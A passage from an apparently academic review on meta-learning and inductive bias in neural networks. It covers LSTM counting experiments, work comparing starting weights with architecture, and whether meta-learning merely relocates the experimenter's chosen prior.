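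The LSTM behaved much as this predicts. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the examples of a new language. When Well and colleagues trained one of the published networks for 55 passes, its errors on the training strings kept falling while its errors on a million test strings rose, most clearly in languages where few test strings had appeared in training.

They also tested the LSTM on the language "ab", "aabb", "aaabbb" and so on. After 1,000 training strings, none with more than 16 a's, it had a perfect score on the original measure, which considers only the 25 most common strings. But it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 a's, and 100,000 training strings extended this only to 45, whereas the symbolic learner's rule works for any number of a's.

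Strings with more than 38 a's occur about once in five million, so this failure hardly affects prediction, but it shows that the LSTM had not learned the rule. Its starting weights still helped a good deal, because after only ten strings, none with more than four a's, the LSTM counted correctly up to 51.

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, think that such networks learn to count. LSTMs meta-trained on samples that favoured simple languages, drawn from a set of 5,000, learned new languages as well as LSTMs whose samples favoured complex ones. They also meta-trained LSTMs on a single language, reshuffling the symbols in each episode. Languages that require counting, such as the one made up of the strings "abc", "aabbcc" and so on, helped as much as the whole set of 5,000, while languages that a simpler mechanism can handle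 hardly helped. GRUs, a related type of network that cannot count in this way, gained nothing from meta-training.

The first of these results is weaker than it looks, because both versions of the training used the same 5,000 languages in different proportions, and a few examples of a new language can outweigh all but a large difference in prior probability. The result with one language is harder to reconcile with a distilled prior, because a learner that gave all its prior probability to one pattern could never learn another. Goodale and colleagues did not look for a counter inside their networks, so the mechanism is inferred from the networks' behaviour.

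All of these experiments used MAML or something close to it. Binz and colleagues point out that the Bayesian result applies to networks that learn through their activations, with fixed weights. If a network can adapt only by a few gradient steps, meta-learning finds the best starting weights for those steps, which need not encode the modeller's prior. The criticism is therefore stronger against using MAML to install a chosen prior than against meta-learning in general.

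### Starting weights or architecture

The GRU result also shows that starting weights cannot make up for everything. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured how much starting weights can make up for. They meta-trained 430 plain layered networks, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers, using a version of MAML that also learns the size and direction of the inner step. For comparison, they trained the same designs from random starting weights.

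Starting weights mattered most when the new problems resembled the training problems. The first task used logical rules like those of Marinescu and colleagues, with objects shown either as four binary digits or as pictures. With five examples, networks with random starting weights scored between 64% and 73%, depending on architecture and input, while meta-trained networks scored between 82% and 86%. After meta-training, the networks did about as well with pictures as with digits, which is an advantage over a symbolic model that needs the features listed.

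In the second task, the networks had to learn a function from noisy examples. The function gives the remainder after division by some number, so if the divisor is 7, 23 gives 2. Networks trained on odd divisors did fairly well on even ones in the same range. But when Bencomo and colleagues trained networks on divisors up to 20 and tested them on 21 to 40, the mean squared error was above 50 for every architecture. Always answering with the average value would give an error of about 80.

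Given 100 examples, the meta-trained networks did worse than networks of the same design that started from random weights and took ten training steps. The meta-trained networks had errors between 52 and 113, compared with 22 to 49 for the others. Their strong bias, learned from tasks unlike the new ones, had become a disadvantage. One LSTM produced curves like those of its training divisors even when the examples clearly showed a different pattern.

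The third task was Omniglot with 20 categories and five examples of each, where guessing gives 5% accuracy. The last column of the table gives results for networks meta-trained only on ancient alphabets before the same test.

| Architecture | Random start, 200 steps | Meta-trained on all training alphabets | Meta-trained on ancient alphabets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain layered | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
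| Convolutional | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

Meta-training raised the transformer's accuracy from near chance to almost that of the convolutional network, but with a narrower set of training tasks, the transformer's accuracy fell by 34 percentage points and the convolutional network's by only five. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in a picture, whatever its training tasks were. An assumption built into the architecture keeps working on unfamiliar problems if it is true of them, whereas starting weights reflect only what the training tasks contained.

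### Who supplies the prior

These results bear on an objection to the whole approach. Researchers often present meta-learning as a way for a network to learn its biases instead of having them built in. The objection is that it only moves the building-in to another place:

1. A network that succeeds fully in meta-training predicts like a Bayesian learner whose prior is the task distribution.
2. The experimenter chooses the task distribution.
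3. So the experimenter has chosen the prior, as a collection of samples instead of a formula.
4. So meta-learning explains where a bias comes from no better than a prior written by hand.

Goodman's marbles make the step from the first two premises to the third concrete. Suppose a share $u$ of the training bags hold a single colour, half of them black and half white, and every other bag is an even mixture. A first black marble is equally likely from either kind of bag, so it does not change the probability that the new bag is uniform. The best prediction that the next marble is black is therefore

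$$P = u \cdot 1 + (1-u)\cdot\tfrac12 = \frac{1+u}{2}.$$

At $u = 0.9$ this is 0.95, the marble model's value at $\alpha = 0.1$. At $u = 0.1$ it is 0.55, the marble model's value at $\alpha = 10$. An experimenter who sets $u$ therefore decides as much about generalisation as a modeller who sets $\alpha$. Marinescu and colleagues describe how one could give a network the shape bias in the same way, by drawing rules about shape more often than rules about other features.

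The first premise is a simplification. Binz and colleagues describe experiments in which Sreejan Kumar and others trained networks only on tasks with a simple underlying structure. The networks still did better on matched tasks without that structure, whereas people did better on the structured ones, so the networks' bias did not come from the training tasks alone. The results on counting and on ancient alphabets support the same conclusion. The experimenter therefore supplies the bias through the architecture as well as the tasks. This requires only a small amendment to the objection and hardly helps the defenders of meta-learning.

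They can reply better to the second premise by pointing out that the tasks could come from nature. Binz and colleagues imagine a biologist predicting the size of a newly discovered insect species from three specimens measuring 16, 12 and 15 cm. A Bayesian modeller might assume that species average 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3, and that individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2. The prediction is then 13.8 cm, slightly below the specimens' average of 14.3. But the 10 and the 3 are guesses. With a large database of real measurements, the biologist could meta-train a network on one species after another, and the network would learn the prior from the data.

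Some of the networks in earlier sections were trained on something close to a child's experience. Colunga and Smith based the proportions of their training categories on nouns that toddlers know, so if the network acquires a shape bias, much of that bias comes from English. This has mostly not yet been done for networks trained on episodes. Irie and Lake wrote in 2024 that they knew of no successful meta-learning model whose episodes imitated a child's surroundings.

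Irie and Lake's own account of why meta-learning works also supports the objection. They trace many classic failures of neural networks to a lack of incentive and practice. For example, a network that learns one task after another tends to forget the earlier ones, because its loss counts only the current task and so doesn't penalise forgetting. If each training episode ends with questions about all the tasks so far, the network learns to remember them. But someone has to notice the missing ability and design episodes that reward it, and they list this need for human engineering among the method's limitations.

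Everyday life may give children the right incentives without a designer, by pressing them to learn new words quickly and combine them with old ones at once. Irie and Lake mention this possibility, which Lake and Baroni also raise, as do Jacob Russin and colleagues in a commentary on the article by Binz and colleagues. Preschoolers can work out the combined effect of two visual changes while infants apparently cannot, which fits the idea but would also fit brain maturation alone.

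A further difficulty is that experience does not come divided into episodes. In the insect example, someone had already sorted the measurements in the database by species. A child hears "dax" in the middle of other talk, and nothing marks the start of a new learning problem or shows which later event will test it. The work on sequence prediction offers a partial answer. Clustered repetition led Chan and colleagues' transformers to use their context, and such repetition occurs in natural text without anyone arranging it.

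The remaining reply, which concerns the conclusion, is that every learner starts with something, so it is unfair to demand that meta-learning start with nothing. This is right, but it means we have to compare how much knowledge each learner starts with, and what kind. McCoy and Griffiths generated all their training languages with a 21-kilobyte program, whereas large language models start from hundreds of gigabytes of text. Yet the program's operations for building languages still build in detailed assumptions about what languages are like. The marble model assumes much less, and learns from the bags whether they are uniform.

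By that standard, the objection succeeds against distillation as an account of where human biases come from. McCoy and Griffiths, however, describe meta-learning only as a tool for building models with known biases, so that researchers can test which bias gives the most human-like learning. The objection is much weaker against a network that acquires its bias from something like a child's own vocabulary, since the tasks are then part of what the model is meant to explain.
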